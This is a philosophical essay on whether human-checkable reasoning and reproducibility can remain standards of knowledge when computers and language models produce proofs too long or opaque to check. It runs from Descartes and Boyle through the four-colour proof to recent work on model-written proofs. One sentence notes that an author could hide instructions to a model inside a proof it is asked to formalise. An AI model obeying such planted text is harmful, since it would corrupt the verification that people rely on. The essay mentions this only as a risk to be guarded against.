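# Whether human-examinable reasoning and reproducibility can remain standards of knowledge when machines reason beyond human checking

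## How experience, personal scrutiny and repetition became standards of knowledge

Since the seventeenth century, scientists and philosophers have mostly judged claims to knowledge by three standards. A claim about the world should be testable against experience, so that an observation or experiment could show it to be wrong. The reasoning behind it should be examinable, meaning that a competent person can check every step. And other people should be able to reproduce the result. These standards took shape when people did all of the observing, arguing and repeating. Computer programs now write proofs, predict the shapes of proteins and carry out pieces of research, and nobody can check all of what they produce. For example, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, came out in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code.

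Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher brought the problem to a wide public in February 2023 with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, Schmidt had run Google, and Huttenlocher was a computing dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that the scientific method grew out of printing, which let scholars share their findings and repeat each other's work quickly. Knowledge then accumulated in steps that people could test and teach. In their view, people trusted Enlightenment science because somebody had tested each stage of a repeatable procedure. A language model (a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and writes new text from them) condenses more writing than a person could hold in mind and returns an answer in seconds, but neither its users nor its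 makers can trace why it gave that answer. So people may gain knowledge without gaining understanding, although the two had previously grown together. The three writers conclude that people will need entirely different methods to justify what the machines produce, and that those methods may never give the same certainty.

Two days later, Berkowitz (2023) drew a religious parallel in *The New Human-Machine World*. He read the essay as saying that the Enlightenment freed people from dogma, and that artificial intelligence makes knowledge inaccessible to humans again, with an inhuman intelligence in God's former place.

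The evidence in the original essay is weaker than its conclusion. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. It listed plausible articles, but one had a real title with the wrong date and the rest did not exist. They also warned that repeating a question on another day, or rewording it slightly, can produce a different answer. The old standards catch both faults, since a reader can check a library catalogue for the articles and ask a question twice to see whether the answers differ. The harder case is an answer that is right, or very probably right, but whose grounds nobody can examine.

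The history of these standards also combines three separate activities: testing a step in an argument, testing a claim against nature and repeating a procedure. The people who first argued for these activities were worried about different mistakes.

### Four ways for reasoning to escape checking

"Beyond human checking" is also ambiguous. The simplest obstacle is length. A reader who spent ten seconds on each of 17 million lines, eight hours a day, every day, would need about sixteen years, even if every line were easy. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written in the 1620s, Descartes observed that nobody could live long enough to go through every item that bears on some questions. He proposed sorting the items into classes and examining the classes. This helps when the items resemble one another, but much less when each step of an argument is different.

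A process can also be opaque, even when it is short. Under the usual definition, given by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys in 2009, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter to whether the result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Anyone who has the file of a trained neural network can read any number in it and rerun any multiplication, but people usually cannot say which of those operations determined the answer, or whether together they amount to a good reason for it.

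Some arguments are short, public and complete, but still too hard for most people to follow. Most research mathematics is like this, and people rely on specialists who can follow it. A machine might now produce an argument whose ideas even specialists cannot grasp. Descartes expected the human mind to have limits. In his eighth rule, he tells inquirers to stop when they reach something the intellect cannot see into well enough, and in his seventh he allows someone who has tried every route open to humans to declare that a piece of knowledge is beyond the mind's reach. He did not consider what people should do if something other than a person then reached it.

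Finally, an owner can withhold the reasoning. Descartes complained that ancient authors who discovered something certain then obscured it with complications, perhaps because a plain account would have made the discovery look less important, or because they begrudged other people the truth. A company that runs a language model can withhold the model's internal numbers, its training data and its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected the largest models to be so expensive that only a few people and institutions would control them.

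These obstacles have largely different remedies. More readers, or a program that checks the steps, can deal with length. Opacity calls for research into the inside of the model, or for tests that use only its inputs and outputs. Good teaching may overcome difficulty, given time. Withholding ends when the owner publishes, whether by choice or because a court or regulator requires it. One case can also involve several obstacles. An answer from a commercial chatbot is normally both opaque and partly withheld, whereas a long computer proof on a public website may be hard to check only because of its length. People who agree that a result is "uncheckable" may therefore disagree about what follows from it.

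### Experience, and where the drowned are painted

Francis Bacon thought that the learned of his day had barely studied nature. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he describes two routes to general truths. On the usual route, people glance at a few familiar cases, leap to the most general principles and deduce everything else from them. He recommends moving slowly from particular cases to modest generalisations, then to wider ones, and reaching the widest last. He wanted the understanding "hung with weights" to keep it from jumping to general principles too soon.

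Bacon conceded that hasty conclusions win agreement more easily, since they rest on things everybody has seen. He gave this agreement no weight, observing that if all men went mad in the same way, they would agree with one another well enough.

The error that troubled Bacon most is now called confirmation bias. Once people have adopted an opinion, he wrote, they make everything else fit it, and they neglect or explain away the cases that go against it, however many there are. He retells a story about a man who looked at a temple painting of sailors who had made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck. When asked whether he now admitted the power of the gods, the man replied by asking where the painter had put those who drowned after making their vows. The story illustrates Bacon's rule that a negative instance counts for more than a positive one when people try to establish a general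 truth. He made the same complaint about Aristotle, who he thought had referred to experiments only after settling on his conclusions.

So experience alone was not the standard. Bacon called unplanned experience a groping in the dark, and he found that natural history relied on rumour and contained nothing properly counted, weighed or measured. He wanted investigators to write down their observations, because memory cannot hold them, and arrange them in tables. Before affirming any explanation, they should reject those that negative cases rule out. When a generalisation goes further than the cases it came from, they should check whether it points to new cases, which would act as a kind of guarantee for the claim. This last requirement is close to the modern demand that a theory make predictions.

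Bacon is difficult to cite in defence of the unaided human mind against machines, because he had little faith in it. He wrote in his preface that the mind should not take its own course and that the work of the understanding should go on "as if by machinery". He compared doing science with the intellect alone to trying to move an obelisk with bare hands, and thought that bringing in more people or cleverer people would not help. He even considered it a merit of his method that it left little to individual brilliance, just as drawing with a ruler and compass depends little on a steady hand.

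Yet he did not want a store of results that nobody had thought through. In his best-known comparison, the ant only collects and uses, the spider spins webs out of its own substance, and the bee gathers material and digests it. He thought the philosopher should, like the bee, transform what he collects before storing it in the understanding. He also linked power to explanation, arguing that people who do not know a cause cannot produce its effect. His own history of medicine is hard to reconcile with this, because he cites with approval the Roman writer Celsus, who admitted that physicians found the treatments first and looked for the causes afterwards.

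### Scrutiny, and the weakness of memory

Descartes was concerned with a different mistake, relying on the opinions of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method*, his most detailed account of method is in the *Rules*, which he never finished and never mentioned in his publications or letters. In the third rule, he argues that even if all authors were honest, they contradict one another, so a reader would not know whom to believe. Following the majority would not help, because on a difficult question a few people are more likely to have found the truth than many. Even if all authors agreed, learning what they said would not be enough, since a person who had memorised every proof that others have given would still not be a mathematician without the ability to solve a new problem.

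That leaves two sources of knowledge. The first is intuition, by which Descartes means a conception so clear and distinct to an attentive mind that it leaves no room for doubt. People know by intuition that they exist and that a triangle has three sides. The second is deduction, which draws a necessary conclusion from things already known for certain. Each step of a deduction is an intuition. To see that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, a person has to see that 2 and 2 make 4, that 3 and 1 make 4, and that the equality follows.

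Someone at the end of a long deduction no longer has the beginning in view. They remember having seen that each link joined the next, so the deduction, in Descartes' phrase, borrows its certainty from memory, which is weak. In the seventh rule he supposes that he has worked out how a magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but does not yet see how A relates to E. His cure is to run through the series repeatedly, faster each time, until he passes from first to last with hardly anything left to memory and seems to see the whole at once. He warns that the smallest oversight breaks the chain and destroys the certainty of the conclusion.

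Descartes did not calculate how the risk of a slip in checking grows with the length of an argument, but the arithmetic is simple. If a careful reader wrongly approves one step in a thousand, and these slips are independent, the chance of checking 100 steps without a slip is about 90 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is about 37 per cent, and for 10,000 it is less than one in 20,000. A slip in the checking does not make the theorem false, and mathematicians repair many of the gaps they find. But a single reading by one person stops being enough to certify an argument well before the argument reaches a million steps.

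Descartes left it unclear whether a reader must grasp a whole proof at once or may check it step by step. Gaukroger, in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, reports a reading by the philosopher Ian Hacking on which deduction has no real part in knowledge. On this reading, going through a proof repeatedly only helps the reader reach the point of simply seeing the conclusion, and someone who has only verified the proof link by link does not fully know the theorem. Descartes' text also supports a more lenient view. He compares a deduction to a long chain and says that someone who has seen each link join the next may fairly claim to have seen how the first connects with the last. Philosophers of mathematics now call a proof surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole. Which proofs qualify depends on whether "as a whole" means at a glance or merely from end to end. The lenient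 version admits proofs that take a specialist a year to check, but both versions exclude a proof that would take longer than a lifetime.

Descartes distrusted other people's opinions largely because they might be wrong. John Locke argues in the first book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that such opinions do not amount to knowledge even when they are right. He holds that people have only as much real knowledge as they themselves consider and comprehend, and that they might as well hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by other men's understandings. What was science in the person who worked it out is, for Locke, mere opinion in someone who accepts it on a famous name. He adds that nobody would call Aristotle knowledgeable if he had only repeated someone else's views with confidence.

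A more reliable source would not answer this complaint. By Locke's standard, someone who trusted an oracle that was never wrong would have no more knowledge than someone who trusted Aristotle's name. Borrowed knowledge can still be useful, as it was to navigators who crossed oceans with tables of logarithms they could not have computed. Their success counts against Locke's comparison of borrowed knowledge to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to spend it. But he limited the claim to the sciences and to "rational and contemplative Knowledge", where the aim is to comprehend something, and there it is easier to defend.

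### Kant's test of conviction

Descartes and Locke had left checking to the individual, but a person in the grip of an illusion also feels certain. Immanuel Kant addresses this problem near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he separates conviction, which rests on grounds that hold for anyone who has reason, from persuasion, which rests on some peculiarity of the person judging. The two feel the same to that person, so the test has to come from outside. Kant's test is whether the judgment can be communicated and found to hold for all human reason. He describes this as an experiment in which people put their grounds to others and see whether those grounds work on another mind as they did on their own.

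Kant held that testing a judgment on other people can detect private error but cannot produce conviction. When people of different character agree, we can presume that the object explains their agreement. That presumption can be wrong, because people who were all mad in the same way, as Bacon imagined, would also pass the test.

Kant also wrote the most famous appeal to people to think for themselves. In his essay on the question "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), he blamed people's immaturity on a lack of courage to use their own understanding, and his first example of the comfortable alternative was a book that understands on one's behalf. This appeal is compatible with the test of communication. In a 1786 essay on orientation in thinking, he defined thinking for oneself as looking for the final touchstone of truth in one's own reason, but he also asked how well people would think if they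 could not think together with others. Each person judges for themselves and uses other people's judgments to find out where their own is merely private. If a machine cannot put an argument into a form that people can follow, the argument cannot be tested this way, because nobody can present its grounds to others for them to judge.

Kant also thought, in the *Critique*, that mathematics needs no outside check, because mathematicians have to exhibit their concepts in a figure or in symbols, where anything unfounded shows up at once. This is believable for his example, the angles of a triangle, but much less so for a book-length proof. He also thought it absurd to hold an opinion in pure mathematics, where one must either know or abstain from judging. In other subjects he accepted degrees of confidence and proposed to measure them by a bet, since a man who would stake one ducat on his view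 may hesitate at ten. A mathematician who is 99.9 per cent sure of a theorem because a program has approved the proof seems to have the attitude that Kant ruled out.

### Repetition, and the trouble with air-pumps

The demand that others be able to reproduce a result owes a great deal to one expensive instrument, the air-pump. In 1659 Robert Hooke built one for Robert Boyle, an English natural philosopher, who used it to remove most of the air from a glass globe. In one trial Boyle put a mercury barometer inside. As the pump drew the air out, the column of mercury sank, and Boyle took this as evidence that air pressure had been holding it up. Air-pumps were so rare that few people could see this for themselves.

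The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described Boyle's solution in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). Boyle performed trials in front of witnesses, whose number and standing supported his reports, as in a court of law. For everybody else, he wrote the trials up at length, with engravings of the apparatus, incidental circumstances and accounts of failed attempts. Distant readers could use this detail to build a pump and repeat a trial. Far more often, they could picture the trial so fully that repeating it seemed unnecessary, which Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing. Boyle also kept the facts separate from his views on their causes, so that people who disagreed about the causes could still accept the facts.

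The philosopher Thomas Hobbes accepted very little of it. He argued that the pump leaked and that the witnesses were a select company rather than the public. He also argued that no number of witnessed facts could give the certainty that geometry gives by reasoning from definitions and causes, so in effect he was demanding examinable reasoning instead of repetition.

Repeating Boyle's experiments was also harder than his written accounts suggested. Very few air pumps existed in the 1660s, and Shapin and Schaffer found that their builders could not work from the written description alone and relied on contact with a working pump or with people who knew one. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens built his own and found that water from which he had removed the dissolved air stayed up in its tube, when under Boyle's theory it should have fallen. Boyle suspected that the Dutch pump was faulty.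 The English experimenters obtained the effect only in 1663, when Huygens was in London to help. Until then each side could blame the other's pump, because they judged a pump by whether it gave the right results and disagreed about what those results were.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made repetition a principle of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he holds that a single event nobody can reproduce has no significance for science, because only repetition can convince people that they are not looking at a coincidence. He applies this rule to his central idea that science advances by refuting theories. Scientists should not reject a theory over a few stray observations that contradict it, but only when somebody has found a reproducible effect that does. He connects this with Kant, for whom a justification was objective if anyone could in principle test and understand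 it. Popper kept the requirement that others be able to test a claim, but he did not think testing could ever finally justify a theory, and he gave no weight to a scientist's feeling of certainty.

Taken literally, the principle rules out too much. In February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union each recorded a burst of neutrinos from an exploding star. Nobody can repeat that explosion, but physicists still value the observations. Detection by three separate instruments made a local fault an unlikely explanation, as repetition normally does.

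Current usage distinguishes two kinds of repetition. Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same data, code or proof file. Replicability means getting a consistent result from a new study, with new data or an independent method. Either one catches more errors when the repetition is independent of the original work. If a kind of experiment gives a false positive one time in 20, and two laboratories run it separately, both will get a false positive about one time in 400. If both use the same faulty instrument, the second run may not reveal the errors it causes.

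### Three standards, three jobs

Experience connects a claim with the world. Without it, people can reason faultlessly from false premises, and Bacon compared those who reason without experience to spiders spinning webs out of their own substance. Scrutiny of the argument tests whether the conclusion follows. More observation cannot replace this scrutiny, because people can draw bad inferences from any set of observations. Repetition removes local errors, such as those caused by a leaking pump, a misread scale, a lucky draw or a dishonest assistant, but not errors that everyone shares.

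The claim that science earned its trust because people tested each repeatable step seems to combine experience, personal scrutiny and repetition. These do separate jobs, and losing one need not undermine the others. If a program predicts a protein's shape by a process nobody can follow, people can't scrutinize its reasoning, but a laboratory can still measure the protein and compare the result with the prediction, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. People mainly lose the ability to say in advance where the program will go wrong.

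Pure mathematics has relied almost entirely on scrutiny, because no experiment establishes a theorem about all numbers. Repetition has traditionally meant that another mathematician reads the proof, which is more scrutiny. When a proof is too long to read, a computer can recheck the file and get the same verdict every time. But this is reproducibility in the narrow sense, and it does little to reveal a mistake in the checking program or in the statement of the theorem. A long machine proof is therefore a harder case for both standards than a chatbot is, even though its individual steps are far more orderly.

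### Knowledge, justification and understanding

The dispute also depends on what people want the standards to secure. Philosophers usually start from the idea that knowing something requires at least a true belief that is more than a lucky guess. They call whatever makes it more than a lucky guess justification, which is surprisingly hard to define. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago comes to believe the right time and has a decent reason, but is still only lucky. Edmund Gettier used cases of this general kind in 1963 to show that a true belief backed by good reasons can fall short of knowledge. Kant defined knowledge as requiring grounds sufficient both for the person who judges and for everyone else.

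Understanding goes beyond knowing that a claim is true. A person who understands why it is true can explain it and apply the explanation to new cases. Understanding also comes in degrees, while knowledge of a single fact does not seem to. Descartes was describing understanding when he said that memorising proofs does not make someone a mathematician, and so was Locke when he tied knowledge to what a person comprehends, but neither separated it from knowledge. Most philosophers now accept that a patient can know that a drug works without knowing how. In this sense of "know", the "gap" between knowledge and understanding that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher announced is already familiar, though machines make it much more common.

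Philosophers disagree most deeply over what justification requires. Suppose a child types 347 × 286 into a calculator and gets 99,242. She does not know how the calculator works and could not do the multiplication on paper. Internalists say she is justified in believing the answer only if she has reasons for it that she can identify by reflection. Externalists say it is enough that her belief was formed in the right way, which for the reliabilists among them means by a process that mostly yields true beliefs.

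The demand for accessible reasons has a strong and a weak form, and people arguing about machines often shift from one to the other. In the strong form, which Descartes and Locke asked for, the child needs reasons for the answer itself, so she must be able to multiply. In the weak form, she needs only a reason for relying on the calculator, for instance that it has always agreed with her teacher so far. Nearly everyone who uses a scientific instrument meets the weak demand, but few could meet the strong one. Descartes' definition of method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, combines two aims that these later schools separate. He wanted rules so reliable that anyone who followed them exactly would never mistake something false for true, and he expected that person to reach a true understanding of everything within their capacity.

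The four obstacles affect the two sides differently. Someone who makes the strong demand loses justification whether the argument is too long, too opaque, too hard or locked away. Someone who asks only for a process that works can accept length, difficulty and a good deal of opacity, provided that the process does work. To check this, outsiders need its track record, including the failures, and an owner who can withhold the reasoning can usually withhold the failures too.

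## The view that a person must be able to follow the argument

The strong demand for reasons is easiest to defend in mathematics, because mathematicians already distinguish proof from good evidence. If a leading number theorist tells a student that a statement is true, the student has an excellent reason to believe it, but she cannot claim to have proved it. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg use this kind of case in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* to distinguish very strong justification from properly mathematical justification. Someone who follows a proof can see the grounds for its conclusion and does not need to know anything about the skill, honesty or track record of whoever wrote it. If nobody can follow a machine's argument, everybody is in the student's position, and on this view, as on Locke's, making the machine more reliable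 would not change that.

The modern debate began with a problem about colouring maps.

### The four-colour proof of 1976

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof that they are in 1879. It stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

Kempe's strategy remained useful despite the mistake. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. A list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, is unavoidable if every such map must contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map. To show this, one typically shrinks the configuration, colours the smaller map with four colours, and turns the result into a four-colouring of the original. An unavoidable list of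 reducible configurations therefore contradicts the supposition and proves that no map needs five colours. Kempe's list consisted of a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, but his proof of reducibility failed for five.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, found a much longer list that works. In their own account, they explain how they showed that a list is unavoidable, and a patient reader can follow this part. They represent each country as a point and join the points of neighbouring countries with lines. In the maps that matter here, the lines form triangles and every country has at least five neighbours. A country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. With V points and E lines, the charges add up to 6V − 2E, because each line has two ends. Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6 for a network of triangles, so the total is always 12. They then move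 charge between countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and they can list the surroundings in which this can happen.

For example, one rule has each country with five neighbours give 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. The five-neighbour country can stay positive only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it needs at least six five-neighbour countries around it to become positive, and two of those six must touch each other. A country with eight or more neighbours cannot collect enough to become positive. So every map of this kind contains two adjacent five-neighbour countries, or a five-neighbour country next to a six-neighbour one. Neither configuration is reducible, so this rule proves nothing about colouring. Appel and Haken made about 500 changes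 to their rules and analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand before they had a list that worked.

Appel and Haken needed computers to show that the configurations were reducible. The program had to consider the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration. A ring of 14 countries has about 199,000 colourings, even if those that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one. Appel and Haken reduced 1,482 configurations for the final proof, and the project used 1,200 hours on three computers. They thought a person could check the rules for moving charge in a couple of months, but that checking the reductions by hand would be virtually impossible. The journal's referees read the notes on the charges and used an independent program to check the reductions.

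The number of cases is only part of the difficulty, because a single case can already be too much for a person. Tanswell and Berg joke that people may have the patience for 1,482 cases, since the phone game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

Nobody has yet found a proof of the four-colour theorem that avoids computers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), a 1997 proof needed only 633 configurations, while one posted in March 2026 uses 8,202 because Carsten Thomassen and his co-authors were looking for a faster way to colour maps. Thomassen says he will never stop thinking about a proof without a computer.

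### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could not accept the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem and keep their old idea of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his reasoning. Traditional proofs convince mathematicians, can be surveyed, and can be formalised, or rewritten in a language with explicit rules of inference. The 1976 proof is convincing, and Tymoczko granted that it could be formalised. Georges Gonthier later formalised a proof of the theorem. But nobody can survey the 1976 proof, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime.

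Mathematicians fill this gap by running a computer. Their confidence in the run depends on whether the program was right and the hardware worked, which people learn from experience. Tymoczko therefore described the computer run as an experiment. He concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, or through experience, and that anyone who calls it a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". Hardware faults do occur. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered one in the way early Pentium processors divided certain numbers when his program for generating primes produced errors.

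He thought people would then have to give up four common beliefs about mathematics: that they know every theorem a priori, without relying on experience; that mathematics has no empirical content; that it uses proofs rather than experiments; and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

Tymoczko wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the four color theorem. The blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) is unusually frank about what people rely on instead. Its writer tends to believe that Appel and Haken were right, but says he has no first-hand knowledge and mentions that he knows Appel's son well.

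The argument is weakest where it depends on the word "survey". Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step, an ambiguity also found throughout Descartes' account of deduction. Following the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, they call a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps together are enough. The four-colour proof does quite well globally, since it is easy to see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but it is not locally surveyable. Yet Tymoczko conceded that a complete printout of the calculations would be of little use to mathematicians, which suggests that reading every step would not give them much insight.

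The logician Dag Prawitz accepts that the theorem rests partly on experience but not that this makes it less certain, and he thinks a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker went further in 1980, arguing that ordinary proofs also rest on experience, because anyone who calculates by hand relies on having done the sums correctly. Kempe's proof was wrong even though it was short enough for anyone to survey. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the new proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

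A defender of Tymoczko can reply that the possibility of error was never the main point. A reader who redoes a hand calculation sees for herself that each line follows, while rerunning the program shows her only that it produces the same result.

### Wittgenstein on copying a proof

The demand that proofs be surveyable comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed it in the late 1930s in remarks later published as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He wrote that people call something a proof only if it is easy to reproduce, and that they must be able to decide with certainty whether two proofs are the same. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *"A mathematical proof must be surveyable"*, takes him to mean that people can copy a proof reliably, as they copy a picture.

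Wittgenstein used this idea to separate proofs from experiments. A chemist who repeats an experiment sets up the same conditions and waits to see what happens. Someone who copies a proof copies the result along with the steps, and if the result comes out differently, she has not repeated the proof. A person who reruns the four-colour program seems more like the chemist. The philosopher Stuart Shanker concluded in 1987 that Appel and Haken had solved the four-colour problem empirically and had not proved a theorem. Shanker therefore held, unlike Tymoczko, that the meaning of "proof" had not changed.

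Secco and Pereira reject this conclusion. They argue that a computer running the program is calculating, and that a person who followed the same instructions by hand would be doing the same thing very slowly. The program's description gives the rule for the calculation, and people can survey that rule. On their reading, people cannot survey some parts of the proof, but it is still mathematics.

It is unclear whether Wittgenstein's work supports excluding computer proofs. Mühlhölzer argues that he was criticizing the attempt to found mathematics on logic or set theory, which produces patterns of proof too unwieldy to take in. Juliet Floyd, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"*, denies that he was setting a test that every proof must pass to count as verified. Büttner (2017), in *Surveyability and mathematical certainty*, reads him as giving a condition for using the word "proof",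 namely that people can agree, just by looking, on whether something has the right structure, but adds that this condition does not describe how people actually use the word. Most mathematicians now call the 1976 result a proof, so Shanker needs some reason besides ordinary usage to say they are mistaken.

### Proofs that nobody has checked, and proofs that nobody could

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Likewise, if a computer uses our own methods of proof and makes no mistake, it produces an ordinary proof, even if no mathematician can follow it. People may reasonably worry that it contains an error, but that is a worry about whether the proof is correct and doesn't change what "proof" means.

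This seems right about proofs, and it defeats the claim that the 1976 result forced mathematics to adopt a new concept of proof. Defenders can still restate their standard as a condition on knowledge. A correct proof locked in a drawer is a proof, but it gives nobody knowledge of the theorem. People who rely on a computer's report that a proof exists have good evidence that it does, and this evidence comes from experience. Teller's reply does not address that claim. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

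Long human proofs are a harder problem for this view. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person can survey it. Even mathematicians who worked on it expect it to contain errors, although they believe experts could fix them. If one person must follow the whole argument, then nobody knows this theorem either.

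Some defenders could accept this and treat the classification with more caution. A more attractive answer is to require that someone in the community has followed each step, even if no one person has followed them all. This would admit the classification and still exclude the 1976 proof. But it gives up Descartes' and Locke's idea that each knower must see the grounds for herself, since a mathematician who uses the classification has to rely on colleagues for most of it.

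Another answer is that people can summarise human proofs. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, observe that even enormous human proofs usually break down into lemmas and key ideas, whereas proofs from automated systems often have little visible structure. They also cite results in logic showing that some true statements cannot be proved much more briefly within a given formal system. However, they do not measure how often machine proofs are hard to summarise, and Appel and Haken's strategy for proving the four-colour theorem fits into a few paragraphs. If a readable plan is enough to make a long human proof acceptable, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for the four-colour proof.

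### Why a proof by a language model might never be enough

Language models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that a person can often read. In 2025 Tanswell and Berg argued that such proofs still cannot give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become.

They begin with a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. In it, an imaginary operation called "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" for every sum anybody has ever done, but different answers beyond some enormous number. A language model also learns from a finite set of examples, and every finite set fits many different rules. Its past answers therefore cannot guarantee that in the next proof it will use a mathematical term as mathematicians do. It might have learned a rule by which 2 + 2 makes 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it makes 5.

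So confidence in an unread proof can only be probabilistic, and Tanswell and Berg think that no degree of probability amounts to mathematical justification. Their best evidence is the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen smaller numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that is not prime passes any one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion times. The test may be more reliable than many published proofs, but mathematicians do not count it as a proof, so they evidently want something besides reliability. Kenny Easwaran argues that a proof must convince an expert through its steps alone, whereas someone who relies on the test must also trust that the numbers were chosen at random.

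An obvious objection is that people also learn from finite examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that mathematicians share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows their misunderstandings to be rare and easy to correct, whereas models are already known to respond in strange and arbitrary ways. This answer is in tension with their claim that the argument would hold however much models improved. If models' strange responses became as rare as mathematicians' misunderstandings, experience would support trusting models too. The remaining difference would be the shared biology and culture, which seem to matter mainly as evidence that people will keep agreeing, and a long record also provides such evidence. Much of Tanswell and Berg's evidence on what models can do comes from 2023 and 2024, including a study in which GPT-4 failed logic puzzles, and none of it is later than mid-2025.

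The puzzle about rules also matters much less once somebody reads the proof. A reader who sees "2 + 2 = 5" on line 1,389 can reject it without knowing what concept the model had learned. Tanswell and Berg accept that an argument is a proof if people can check it in the usual way, so their conclusion depends on showing that people mostly can't.

They describe this with the writer Cory Doctorow's image of the reverse centaur, in which a machine does the thinking and a human is left to watch for mistakes. Expert readers often look at a proof's overall plan and assume that its author wrote in good faith, and they know where human authors tend to slip. But a model can go wrong anywhere, even in routine passages, and it writes fluently whether or not it is right. Readers also find it harder to stay alert as mistakes become rarer.

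This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and Tanswell and Berg admit that the general claim that people are poor at spotting errors is too broad to test directly. They also cite studies suggesting that referees often do not check human papers thoroughly, which narrows the contrast with machine proofs. Worse checking also need not mean more undetected mistakes. Suppose 10 proofs in 100 are wrong and readers catch 80 per cent of them, so two get through. If a better model gets only one in 100 wrong and bored readers catch half of those, an average of 0.5 per 100 gets through. Above all, difficulty is a matter of degree, and someone who does work through a model's proof and understands every step seems to meet the strong demand in full.

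Tanswell and Berg do not think computers can take over the checking either. A language model would first have to translate the informal proof into a formal language that a proof assistant, a program for checking formal proofs, can read. If the proof assistant rejects the translation, the mistake may be in the translation and not in the original proof. If it accepts the translation, the model may still have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. An author might even hide instructions to the model in the text. Somebody would have to read the formal version to rule out such changes, which brings back the problem of vigilance.

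These objections apply mainly when a model does the translating. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, describes an alternative in which people state the theorem formally themselves and the model only searches for a formal proof. The model then has no informal proof to mistranslate, and people have to read the statement and its definitions rather than the whole argument. Tanswell and Berg could still say that trust in the checking program is a matter of probability, as they do about the four-colour computation, but that would put such proofs in the same class as a theorem that mathematicians have accepted for decades. Tanswell and Berg would also still need to explain what makes justification mathematical. They discuss surveyability, Easwaran's condition and the idea that experts could fix any errors, but find borderline cases for each and do not settle on one.

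### Letting machines suggest and people justify

Scientists can keep the strict standard and still make heavy use of opaque machines. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between how scientists come upon an idea and how they justify it. He argues that a neural network's opacity matters when they treat its output as a finding in its own right. If they use the output only to decide where to look, they can use ordinary methods to justify what they find.

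His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. In 2021 a team of mathematicians and machine-learning researchers wanted to know whether a knot's signature, a number that comes from an algebraic description of the knot, was connected to geometric measurements of the space around it. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time on knots it had not seen, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the geometry were probably connected.

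The researchers then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each input. Three numbers stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they called the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They built special knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved the following theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

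|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space is at its tightest point. Twice the signature is close to the slope, and the geometry limits the difference between them. The proof does not use the network, so it would be equally valid if the network had been right by luck.

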